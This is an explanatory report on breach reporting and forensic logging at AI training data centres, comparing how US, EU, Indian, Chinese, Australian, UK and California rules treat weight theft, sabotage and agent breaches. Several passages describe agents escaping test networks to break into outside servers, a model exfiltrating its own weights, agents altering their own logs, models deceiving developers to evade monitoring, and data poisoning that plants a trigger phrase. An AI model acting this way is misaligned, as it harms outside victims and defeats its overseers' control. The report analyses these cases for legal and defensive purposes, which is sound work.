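# Breach notification and forensic logging for AI compute infrastructure

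## What a breach at an AI training site is and who is involved

Breach notification is the practice, and often the legal duty, of telling others about a break-in at a computer system. The notice may go to a government agency, the people whose data the system held, investors or the public. Forensic logging means keeping records, before any break-in, of what machines and staff do, so that an investigator can later establish what happened and show that the records are authentic. Banks and hospitals have long done both. Applying them to the data centres where companies train advanced AI models is newer, and at the end of 2026 much of the material on it consists of bills, drafts and voluntary guidance.

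A training site is a data centre, or part of one, whose computers train or test advanced AI models. Its most valuable asset is the files containing the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated cost of under half a cent for every thousand tokens (pieces of words) that a trained model processes. Prices have changed since, but someone who steals the weights still avoids the expense of training. Besides the weights, a thief needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure it had before training. RAND's researchers think the thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

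### The layers of a site

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computing side of an AI training site into four zones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as a draft in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It is voluntary for private companies.

The computing zone contains the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the training, and the fast networks that join them into one large machine. The storage zone holds the training data and the models. Users and administrators come in through the access zone, where software checks who they are and moves data in and out. Administrators configure everything else from the management zone, which also contains the monitoring and auditing tools and the job scheduler that assigns tasks to machines.

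Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to other work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers more of these areas, with separate requirements for network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, dated March 2026. It has no legal force and is intended to defend against the most capable states. Together, the two drafts give a workable list of layers: the building, the network, the machines, the scheduling and management software, the storage that holds the weights, and the people.

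Two of these layers matter more to an investigator than their names suggest, and the first is storage. A training run can last weeks or months, so the software regularly saves the partly trained model to a file called a checkpoint, which lets the run restart after a crash. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of existing security standards, points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A site therefore holds many copies that could be stolen, some of them saved long before the model is finished.

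An intruder who takes over the administrators' tools on the management network can reach machines across the whole cluster, and the Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to give that network their highest level of protection. In Guo and Tomlinson's scheme, auditing runs in the same zone as the scheduler, so an intruder there may have the most power over both the machines and the records of what he did.

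### The companies that share it

One company can own everything from the fence to the weights, and the Foundation for American Innovation assumes as much in its analysis. Other sites have several parties. Suppose that a property company owns a building and runs its power, cooling and guards. A compute provider, meaning the company that owns or runs the computers, leases a hall there and fills it with accelerators. A frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable models, rents the accelerators. A contractor sends technicians to replace failed parts and update firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. Contracts differ, but the records would probably fall out roughly like this:

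| Party | Records it is likely to hold | What it could not establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Facility owner | Door and camera records, power use | Whether a visitor copied anything from a machine |
| Compute provider | Network traffic, administrator logins, scheduler and firmware records | Whether a large outbound transfer was theft or a copy the developer had ordered |
| Frontier developer | Training code, staff accounts, checkpoint access, transcripts of its models' actions | Whether someone got at the hardware underneath its software |
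| Contractor | Work orders, names of technicians, its own laptops | What anyone did with a technician's password after he went home |

Someone who steals the technician's password could copy two terabytes of data out of the hall overnight. The compute provider's staff would notice the transfer but assume that the developer was moving a checkpoint. The developer's staff would notice nothing, because the copying took place beneath their software. The contractor would know that the technician was on holiday. Each company's information looks harmless on its own, so the theft becomes visible only when someone combines all three.

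More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on AI incident response on 14 May 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants stressed the need for access to useful evidence and clear responsibilities across vendors. The workshop also identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that an AI vendor's contract may not mention forensic cooperation. Most of this discussion concerns businesses that use AI products, so applying it to training sites is an inference, though a reasonable one. A compute provider with no contractual duty to hand over its traffic records may be slow to do so.

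### Inward and outward breaches

Breaches at a training site run in two directions. In an inward breach, an outsider or an insider gains unauthorized access to the site. In an outward breach, a model or agent running at the site gains unauthorized access to systems elsewhere. (An agent is a model that can run commands and use tools to carry out a task.)

Weight theft is the inward breach that people discuss most. For example, an intruder might obtain a storage administrator's credentials and copy the newest checkpoint to a rented server abroad. Copying data out of a system without authority is called exfiltration. The RAND study identified 38 distinct attack routes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND put the weights of leading models in the terabytes and reasoned that their size makes copying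 easier to spot or prevent. How much easier depends on the speed of the link. Copying one terabyte takes a little over thirteen minutes at ten gigabits per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want a physical limit on the bandwidth leading out of the area where the weights are stored.

Sabotage, unlike theft, can happen without any data leaving the site. For example, an employee could alter a small part of the training data so that the finished model writes insecure software whenever it encounters a certain phrase. According to Legal 500, such poisoning may occur weeks or months before the first odd behaviour, and the change in the model's output is hard to tell from ordinary drift. Instead of looking for a transfer, an investigator would need a history of the data and code that goes back further than many companies keep one.

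In a hypothetical outward case, a developer gives an agent a hacking exercise on a closed test network, but somebody has left a route to the internet open. The agent finds the route, gets into a stranger's server and takes files from it. Similar breaches have since happened, most prominently the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, counts roughly 30 unauthorized-action cases that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party.

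US agencies have also begun to separate the two directions. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for what they call "SI control incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident.

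The agencies' category, however, is narrower than the outward breach. It covers only uninstructed actions, those that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. If someone hijacks the agent by planting text on a web page, which is called prompt injection, the agencies treat the resulting break-in as instructed and exclude it, even though the owner of the breached server faces the same cleanup.

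Some events are both a breach of the site and an attack from it on another machine. Thiergart and colleagues class a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the site as a form of insider threat, and such a model would also be breaking into the machine it copied itself to.

When an agent breaches an outside system, the developer has the agent's transcript and the victim has the logs of the server that the agent entered. The Mitiga co-founder advises victims to treat an agent's account of itself as an unverified claim and to rely on the records of the receiving system. He sells a product in this area, but the advice is sound because an agent that can reach its own logs may be able to change them. The victim may never have heard of the developer, whereas companies that share a hall have contracts with one another.

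### The parts of a reporting duty

Anyone who drafts a reporting duty has to settle six things. The first is who reports, which at the shared site above could be the developer, the compute provider or both. The second is the trigger, the event or state of knowledge that starts the notification window. The third is the length of that window, the time allowed for the first report. The other three are the report's content, its recipient and the follow-up. Follow-up matters because nobody knows much in the first days, so a common solution is to require an early warning, a short first report made before anyone has established the facts, and fuller reports later.

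According to a CNA explainer of 16 September 2026, US securities rules require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if the companies themselves determine that it is material to investors. The disclosure must cover the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact.

A small difference in what triggers the notification deadline can move it by weeks. Suppose an intruder copies a checkpoint on 3 March, an analyst notices a suspicious transfer on 20 March, and the company confirms the theft on 2 April. A 72-hour window closes on 6 March if it starts when the checkpoint is copied, 23 March if it starts with the suspicion, and 5 April if it starts with the confirmation. In the first case, the deadline passes two weeks before the analyst notices the transfer.

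The duty to report also depends on who receives the report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the May workshop, reserves the term "incident reporting" for formal notice to a designated government body and distinguishes it from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. A government agency can investigate and warn other sites, so a rough report on the first day is useful to it. Customers want to know whether their own data or passwords are at risk.

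Victims of an outward breach need technical detail, and the October practices include sharing timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. Investors want to know the financial effects. The public usually has the least use for an unverified first account, and a company that publishes too early may alert an intruder who is still inside. Telling one group does not fulfill a duty to tell another. A company could report promptly to an agency and still break the law by failing to notify the people whose records it lost.

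### Why weight theft fits the existing laws badly

Legislators wrote most notification laws with two events in mind, the theft of personal records and the failure of a service that people depend on. A thief can copy model weights without causing either, because the original files stay in place, the training run continues, and the copy need not contain any customer names.

In the United States, according to Legal 500, breach statutes generally apply when someone acquires specified kinds of personal information, such as Social Security numbers or health records. Extracting a model's weights exposes no personal data, so these statutes generally don't cover it. Definitions based on disruption can also miss weight theft. SecurityWeek reported that for a 2024 exercise, CISA used a definition of an AI incident that covered threats to confidentiality, but only if the incident also disrupted the system's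 behaviour and required intervention. A quiet theft of weights breaches confidentiality without disrupting the system, so it would not qualify. The definition was not binding, but it shows how easily a drafter can leave out weight theft by accident.

Investor rules cover some of the remaining cases, but only for public companies and only when the loss is material. CNA described a similar gap for alarming behaviour found in testing, which a company may have no clear duty to disclose unless there is a data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or a sector-specific trigger.

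If the stolen model is weak, the theft is ordinary trade-secret theft, which companies have long been free to keep to themselves. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting weights, describes how a competitor can reuse, adapt or sell access to a stolen model at negligible marginal cost. That commercial loss falls on the company, which can decide what to do about it.

The case for a special duty to give notice of a breach rests on models whose misuse could hurt other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says in a box on weight security that whoever steals a closed model may run it without its safeguards, and faces none of the legal or reputational pressure that restrains the developer. The argument for compulsory notice is therefore only as strong as the evidence that a given model is dangerous, which is one reason legislators tie such duties to thresholds.

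Weight theft is also hard to undo and hard to trace. Nobody can recall a copied file, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked by 2024. Because copying weights doesn't disrupt the system, the developer may first learn of the theft when the model turns up somewhere else. Even then, the developer may not be able to tell from the copy where it was stolen. Developers also place finished weights in the data centres that serve customers, which can include rented accelerators and shared buildings, according to the CloakLM paper. Investigators would have to rule out those data centres before they could blame the training site.

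### Logs, attestation and enclaves

To rule places out, investigators need records that existed before anyone suspected a theft. A log is a time-stamped list of events, such as logins, file reads and network connections, that software or hardware writes as they occur. Someone with enough control over a machine can usually edit an ordinary log on it. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes or deletions, but it doesn't show events that were never recorded.

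An attestation is a statement, signed by a machine's hardware, that shows a remote party what software and configuration the machine has loaded. It contains measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of that software. A developer who rents accelerators could use it to check that the compute provider's machines are running only the agreed software.

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this protection holds even when an attacker has compromised the operating system. Thiergart and colleagues found that the AI accelerators on sale in March 2026 are not tamper-proof against physical access, and that their makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. RAND's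 guide repeats one vendor's contrary claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against such access.

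## General cyber incident laws that reach a training site

General cyber incident laws apply to a company because of what it sells, how large it is, where it operates or who owns its shares. None of the laws compared here singles out companies that train AI models. After one break-in at a shared site, the landlord, the compute provider, the developer and the maintenance contractor may face different reporting deadlines, and one or two may face none.

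### Working out which laws apply

Under CISA's 2024 proposal for a national reporting rule, a reporting "entity" is a legal person, such as a business or an association, and buildings, hardware and systems are not entities. A training site therefore can't owe CISA a report, but each company inside it might, so the duty to report has to be checked company by company.

Which laws apply to a company depends on where it offers services, how large it is, whether it rents computing to others or only uses it, whether its shares trade publicly, and whether it has defence or other government contracts. Suppose a frontier developer is privately owned, trains on rented machines in Virginia and has no government customers. Neither the disclosure rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, nor the reporting clause in defence contracts applies to it. That leaves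 the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), whose duties have not yet started. If the developer later lists its shares, it comes under the SEC rule. If it moves its training to a rented data hall in Frankfurt, its compute provider comes under the EU's NIS2 Directive, but the developer itself may still have no duty under it.

The adviser then compares the event with each law's definition of a reportable incident, and only afterwards works out the deadline.

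### CIRCIA and its unfinished rule

Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022. According to the text on the US government's govinfo site, the law's reporting duties begin only on the dates CISA sets in a final rule. CISA published a proposed rule on 4 April 2024 but missed an October 2025 deadline for finishing it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

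CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and there was no sign of publication by 4 December. The review can take up to 90 days, which would run to 30 December. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

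Congress wrote the main deadlines into the statute, so the final rule can't change them. A covered company has 72 hours to report after it "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred, and CISA may not require the report sooner. The company must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was too minor to report. The definition of a ransomware attack includes extortion by someone who compromises the confidentiality of data, so a developer that paid a thief not to publish its weights would probably have to report the payment within 24 hours.

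After the first report, the company must promptly send updates whenever it has substantial new or different information. This duty ends when the company notifies CISA that the incident has concluded and has been fully mitigated and resolved. If model weights are stolen, it's unclear when a developer could truthfully say this, because nobody can take back the stolen copy.

The proposed definitions don't explain "reasonably believes", but CISA partly clarifies the phrase in its commentary. A company doesn't need to be certain of the cause, and it may not wait until it has confirmed that someone acted without lawful authority. In the earlier example, where an analyst noticed a suspicious transfer on 20 March and the company confirmed the theft on 2 April, the reporting period would probably start between those dates. If the analyst had confirmed by 22 March that nobody had ordered the transfer,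 the company would find it hard to argue for a later start.

### What counts as a substantial incident

Only a "substantial cyber incident" needs a report. Under the April 2024 proposal, an incident is substantial if it leads to any one of these results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's information system or network
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operational systems and processes
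- a disruption of its ability to do business or to deliver goods or services
- unauthorized access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised cloud provider, other outside host or supply chain

Under this definition, a substantial loss of confidentiality is enough, whereas the definition from CISA's 2024 exercise requires disruption. In its commentary, CISA adopts a meaning of confidentiality that includes protecting proprietary information, so the stolen files need not contain personal data. CISA also expects a "meaningful exfiltration of data" to count in most cases.

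Some intrusions would qualify before anyone knew whether weights had left the site. CISA would typically count an outsider's persistent access to a system as a substantial loss of confidentiality. Even brief access to administrators' credentials, or to the server that checks logins across a network, could be enough. An intruder's access to a training site's management network might therefore be enough by itself to start the 72-hour reporting period.

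"Substantial" has no numerical threshold. CISA lists the type, volume, impact and duration of the loss as factors. The theft of a large checkpoint would presumably qualify because of its volume and value. It is less certain that the theft of a few pages of training code would, though a small theft can become reportable later if the thief leaks the material or credibly threatens to.

The test for whether a developer must report an intrusion also depends on how the intruder got in. If the intruder came through a compromised cloud provider, any unauthorized access to the developer's files counts, even if the loss isn't substantial. CISA thinks the omission of a "substantial" threshold was deliberate, because the SolarWinds and Kaseya attacks, in which intruders reached many organisations through one supplier, helped persuade Congress to pass the law. If the intruder used a flaw in the developer's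 own code, the developer has to report only if the resulting loss or disruption is serious enough.

The statute covers only incidents that cause one of the listed results, so companies don't have to report failed attempts. CISA gives blocked phishing and failed logins as examples. A developer that stopped a thief at the last firewall before the model weights would not have to report the attempt, even though other developers might want to know about it.

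The company that "experiences" an incident must report it, and an incident is defined by harm to that company's own systems. If a developer's agent breaks into another company's server, that company must report the breach if the rule covers it. The developer probably has no duty to report unless the agent also harmed the developer's own systems, even though the developer knows far more about what the agent did. The rule exempts good-faith tests only if the system's owner specifically requested them, so a covered victim would still have to report a breach by an agent taking part in a security exercise that the victim had not requested.

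The final definition may be narrower. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) says that several participants at CISA's public meetings in June 2026 complained that the proposal would flood the agency with low-value reports. CISA did not promise to change the proposal but repeatedly asked for specific wording and objective criteria. The criteria it chooses could affect whether the rule covers theft of model weights. The statute requires CISA to consider the type, volume and sensitivity of the data, which favours covering weights. It also requires CISA to consider how many individuals an incident affects, and a threshold based on that number could exclude a theft of weights that exposed no individual's records.

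### Whether a developer or a compute provider is covered

CIRCIA applies only to companies in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors listed in a presidential directive. These include information technology, communications and the defence industry, but AI has no sector of its own. To decide who belongs to a sector, CISA relies on plans that government and industry groups wrote around 2015, well before today's frontier models existed.

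CISA reads those plans broadly. The food and agriculture sector includes more than 935,000 restaurants and institutional food services, and the commercial facilities sector includes a million office buildings. The agency's few examples of organisations generally outside every sector are advertising and law firms, political parties, graphic designers, think tanks and public interest groups. On this reading, a company that sells access to AI models very likely belongs to the information technology sector.

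To be covered under the proposal, a company must belong to a sector and also either exceed the government's small-business limit for its industry or meet a test written for a particular sector. The small-business limit is based on either employees or revenue.

A large compute provider should be covered on size alone. It might also meet a sector test for information technology, for example by knowingly supplying computing services to the federal government. A large developer would also be covered on size. A young developer with forty staff, little revenue and very expensive weights might not be, so its coverage would depend on the sector tests. One of these covers companies that sell, license or maintain software with privileged access to computing resources. A coding agent that runs commands as an administrator could meet that description, but it's much less clear that a chatbot would. CISA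 seems to have had operating systems and security tools in mind.

The landlord may be covered if it is large enough, since office buildings belong to the commercial facilities sector. The maintenance contractor may well be a small business and therefore not covered, unless it supports federal systems or has a defence contract with its own reporting clause.

Whether AI developers are covered therefore depends largely on the size test. Fein and colleagues report that many participants at the June meetings wanted CISA to remove it entirely. If CISA has done so in the version now at the White House, some developers would be covered only because of their federal customers or the kind of software they sell.

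CISA's commentary offers some support for covering companies that hold frontier model weights. The agency explains that the rule could cover a company because it holds sensitive intellectual property whose compromise could have significant consequences for national or economic security, even if the theft was unlikely to disrupt any critical infrastructure. Frontier model weights fit that description well. But the passage explains how CISA chose its tests for coverage, and a company that meets none of those tests isn't covered, even if its files are valuable.

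When an incident affects two covered companies, both may have to report it. CISA's example is a hospital that can't operate because of a ransomware attack on its medical records supplier. The hospital must report the incident, and the supplier may have to as well. By the same reasoning, a theft through a compute provider's systems could require reports from both the provider and the developer. The statute lets one company file for another, which would be useful in a shared data hall, but the company required to report remains responsible for the report.

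### Enforcement and secrecy

If CISA thinks a company has failed to report an incident, it first asks the company for information, according to the enforcement section on govinfo. It can then issue a subpoena and refer the matter to the Attorney General for a civil action, but it can't simply fine the company for a late report. Under the same section, CISA must consider how difficult it was to determine whether a covered incident had occurred. The proposed rule also provides for referrals that could make a government contractor ineligible for contracts.

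In exchange, the statute protects the reports companies submit. A provision published on govinfo exempts them from freedom-of-information requests, and Fein and colleagues note that regulators are also limited in how they can use them against the company. However, CISA must pass each report to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours of receiving it.

Companies still worry about what a report contains. The proposal covers the function and physical location of affected systems, the weaknesses the intruder exploited and the defences in place, as far as the company knows them. For an AI developer, such a report could reveal where its model weights are stored and how it protects them. In June, participants raised the general risk of collecting these details from many companies in one government database, and CISA signalled that it was open to suggestions for requiring less information.

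### The other regimes

The NIS2 Directive, which the EU adopted in December 2022, requires member states to pass national laws with common minimum duties. It covers cloud computing and data-centre services, among other sectors. Article 23 requires an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that notification. The data-centre category excludes a company's in-house data centre, so a developer that builds a site purely for its own training may not be covered, while a provider renting out the same machines would be.

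An implementing regulation of October 2024 defines a "significant" incident for cloud and data-centre companies, among others, and two of its criteria could cover stolen weights. An incident is significant if it could lead to the exfiltration of the company's own trade secrets. For a cloud provider, it is also significant if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality or integrity of data that the service stores or processes. The second criterion matters at a shared site because the weights are normally the developer's trade secret, not the provider's.

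The SEC's July 2023 rule requires a listed company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The rule covers systems the company uses as well as those it owns, so it still applies to a theft from rented accelerators. The Attorney General can delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety.

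A separate contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires defence contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovery if it affects certain sensitive defence information, the system holding it, or their ability to provide operationally critical support. The clause also applies to subcontractors that handle the information, so a compute provider could come under it because one of its customers does defence work.

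India, China and Australia have shorter deadlines. CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, issued directions in April 2022 that require incidents to be reported within six hours. Its list of reportable incidents includes attacks on systems related to artificial intelligence and machine learning. China's measures, in effect since November 2025, give operators of critical information infrastructure one hour and most other network operators four, but only for incidents above a set grade of severity. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act allows 12 hours if an incident significantly affects the availability of a critical asset, and 72 hours for other relevant impacts.

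The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in Parliament on 12 November 2025. As introduced, the bill would cover data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if the company runs the centre only for its own use. Unlike NIS2, it would therefore cover a large in-house training site.

The table gives the CIRCIA rule's status as of November 2026. The other rows describe each text as first adopted, issued or introduced. Later amendments may have changed some deadlines, so a company should check the current text before relying on a deadline.

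| Law | Who is covered | Trigger | Window for first report | Follow-up | Recipient | Penalty | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CIRCIA | Companies in 16 sectors that exceed a size limit or meet a sector test (proposed) | Reasonable belief in a substantial incident; making a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours after payment | Prompt updates until the company reports the incident resolved | CISA | Subpoena, then civil action | Enacted 2022; final rule under White House review on 11 November 2026; duties not in force |
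| EU: NIS2 | Mostly medium and large companies in listed sectors, including cloud and data-centre services | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for early warning; 72 hours for notification | Final report within a month of notification | National response team or regulator | Top fines of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for "essential" companies | Adopted December 2022; applies through national laws |
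| US: SEC rule | Public companies | The company's decision that an incident is material | Four business days | Amended filing when missing facts emerge | Investors, through a public filing | SEC enforcement | Adopted July 2023; in force |
| US: DFARS clause | Defence contractors and subcontractors with the clause | Discovery of an incident affecting covered information or critical support | 72 hours | Evidence on request | Department of Defense | Contract remedies | Contract clause, binding on those who sign it |
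| India: CERT-In directions | Service providers, data centres, companies and public bodies | Noticing a listed type of incident | 6 hours | Information on request | CERT-In | Fine or up to a year in prison | Issued April 2022; binding |
| China: incident reporting measures | Network operators | Discovery of an incident above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Summary within 30 days of handling the incident | Sector regulator and police, or provincial cyberspace office | Penalties under other laws, heavier for concealment | In force since November 2025 |
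| Australia: critical infrastructure act | Those responsible for critical assets, including some data storage and processing | Awareness of an incident with a relevant impact | 12 hours if availability suffers significantly; otherwise 72 hours | Written record after an oral report | Australian Signals Directorate | Civil penalty | Act of 2018; reporting duty in force since 2022 |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Would add data centres and managed service providers | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours, then a fuller report at 72 hours | Within the 72-hour report | Sector regulator and national cyber centre | Fines linked to turnover | Bill introduced November 2025; no duties until enacted and in force |

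### Stolen weights

Suppose an intruder steals a compute provider's administrator password and copies a developer's newest checkpoint. Training continues, no customer loses service, and no personal data leaves the site. Both companies are large, and neither does defence work there.

Under CIRCIA as proposed, the developer would probably have to report whether or not the loss was substantial, because the intruder reached its nonpublic files through a compromised cloud provider. The provider would have to consider whether the loss was substantial, because the intruder entered its systems directly. But CISA lists access to an administrator's credentials as an example of what may count as substantial, so the provider would be unwise not to report.

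In the EU, the provider has the clearer duty to report. A suspected malicious act has compromised the confidentiality of data on its service, which is enough to require a report under the implementing regulation. The developer must report only if it belongs to one of the listed categories itself, and training models isn't one of them. Selling access to models over the internet might make the developer a cloud computing provider, but only if such access amounts to a shared pool of computing resources that customers can scale up and down, which is open to argument.

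The SEC rule applies only to listed companies, and only if the theft is material to the company's investors. The theft might easily be material to the developer but not to a compute provider with hundreds of other customers. If the developer is privately held, the provider's investors may never learn of the theft from a filing.

If India's directions cover the site, both companies would have to report the theft, because unauthorized access to systems and data is a listed incident. In China, whether the theft must be reported depends on its severity grade, which is based more on harm to national security, public order and the economy than on the price of the file. Australia's 72-hour reporting duty would apply to the provider only if its facility is a critical asset because it serves government or critical infrastructure customers. The defence clause doesn't apply to this theft.

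### A sabotaged training run

In the earlier example, an employee of the developer alters a small part of the training data to plant a flaw in the finished model. He uses his own valid account, the run continues on schedule, and nobody notices for two months.

CIRCIA's proposed definition includes a loss of integrity, which CISA explains as improper modification or destruction of information. The developer has suffered such a loss, but whether it is substantial is harder to judge, because very little data was altered while the effect on the model could be severe. Although the employee's job allowed him to edit the data, it presumably didn't allow him to plant a flaw in it, so the developer could reasonably believe that he acted without lawful authority.

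The compute provider would probably have nothing to report, because its machines worked properly and its customer's employee used a valid account. For the developer, the incident therefore can't qualify as a compromise of its provider, as the theft easily did. If the developer later scrapped the run and postponed a product for months, the incident might also qualify as a disruption of its business.

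NIS2 covers this case less well than the theft. A malicious act has compromised the integrity of data on a cloud service, so a literal reading requires the compute provider to report it. But the provider may be unable to tell that one authorized edit among thousands was hostile. The developer would know, but may not be covered. The 24-hour reporting period starts only when the covered company becomes aware of the incident, which may not happen until a customer chooses to tell it.

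A listed developer would again have to consider materiality, and sabotage could be more serious for investors than theft if the company had already sold the flawed model. The Indian list covers malicious activity affecting AI systems, so the case is more straightforward in Mumbai than in Virginia or Frankfurt. The defence clause would apply only if the training data included covered defence information or the model was part of critical support to the military.

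### Overlapping duties

If an intruder moved between the systems of a listed American developer with a defence contract and a training site in India, the developer could have six hours to notify CERT-In, 72 hours to notify the Department of Defense, 72 hours to notify CISA (once its rule takes effect), and four business days to publish a filing if the incident is material. The deadlines start at different moments, and the reports require different facts, which often have to come from the engineers who are trying to remove the intruder.

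Companies have complained about overlapping reporting requirements for years. A federal council reviewed 52 existing or proposed federal requirements for a September 2023 report, according to security vendor Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*. A law firm's analysis, *CISA's Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements Would Hit a Range of Industries*, found that CISA's proposal overlaps with duties set by five other federal bodies, including the Department of Defense and the SEC. CISA estimated that its proposal would cost industry and government a combined $2.6 billion over eleven years.

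CIRCIA partly addresses duplicate reporting. A company need not report to CISA if another federal agency already requires substantially similar information within a substantially similar time. This exception applies only if CISA has an agreement with that agency and a way to share the reports. Under the proposal, the information must be functionally equivalent, and the other agency's deadline must be early enough for CISA to receive the report by its own deadline. The company must check that a published agreement covers its case. The same conditions apply to its later updates.

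The proposed rule named no existing duty that met the test. Of those in the table, the defence clause looks like the best candidate, because it also allows 72 hours and requires companies to send technical details to a federal agency. The SEC rule looks like a poor candidate, because its deadline runs from a decision about materiality, and companies have good reason to leave the technical details that CISA wants out of a public filing.

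On 29 September 2026, Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* quoted National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements. Earlier that month, Fein and colleagues noted that CISA had promised to coordinate with other agencies but not to revisit the "substantially similar" test, and they thought any relief could be limited. People outside the government can't know which view is right until the rule is published.

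Another approach is a single reporting portal, which the European Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. The EU's cybersecurity agency would run it, and companies could use it to file reports under NIS2, the EU's data protection law and several other acts. This would save a company from having to find the right office during a crisis. The portal alone would not give those laws the same trigger or make them require the same facts, so a company might still have to work out several deadlines before filing.

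CISA's improved form, released on 9 November 2026, collects details of attacks in standard terms so that analysts can connect related incidents. MeriTalk reports that it does not change existing duties or put CIRCIA into effect. CIRCIA's exemption covers only reports to other US federal agencies, so even with every agreement in place, a company that had reported a theft to CISA would still have to report it to CERT-In.

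## Reporting duties written for AI developers

A company that trains a large enough model may also have to report because it trained the model, regardless of its sector or shareholders. Such duties are in force in California and the European Union. New York's begin on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed its own law. In early December 2026, developers faced a White House demand and several pending bills at the US federal level.

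Most of the American texts define the models they cover by the amount of computation used to train them. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ operations (individual additions and multiplications), counted over the original training and any later fine-tuning. A company that only rents out the machines doesn't meet this threshold, because it doesn't train models.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate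 authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of a critical safety incident, in the copy of the code that Counsel Stack publishes, has four parts:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
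- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Under the first part, a thief can copy every file of a finished model and the developer has nothing to report until somebody is hurt as a result. Suppose the checkpoint copied on 3 March in the earlier example helps a criminal attack a hospital in September, and a patient dies. The 15 days would start when the developer discovered the incident, which presumably means learning of both the death and its link to the stolen copy, so the report would come too late to serve as a warning.

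The second part adds little to a developer's legal exposure. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars in damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. Frontier weights might be worth that much, but the loss has to arise from something the model does, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Theft of the weights by a person therefore doesn't qualify. A model copying its own weights out of the site might qualify, but someone would have to show that this caused a billion-dollar loss even though the developer still had the originals.

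The law would not require developers to report most outward breaches either. If an agent leaves a test network and takes files from a stranger's server, the developer has lost control of it, at least for a while, but nobody has been injured. The developer would have to report the breach only if the agent had also deceived it in the way described in the fourth part, or if the damage reached the catastrophic threshold.

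The definitions also may not cover weights stolen early in training. A frontier developer includes a company that has started training and intends to use enough computation, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. In a run planned for 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every checkpoint from the first third falls below that threshold. On a literal reading, these are not yet the weights of a frontier model, so their theft might not be a reportable incident even if it later led to a death. A court could apply the threshold to the planned run instead, but the developer could cite the wording to argue against this.

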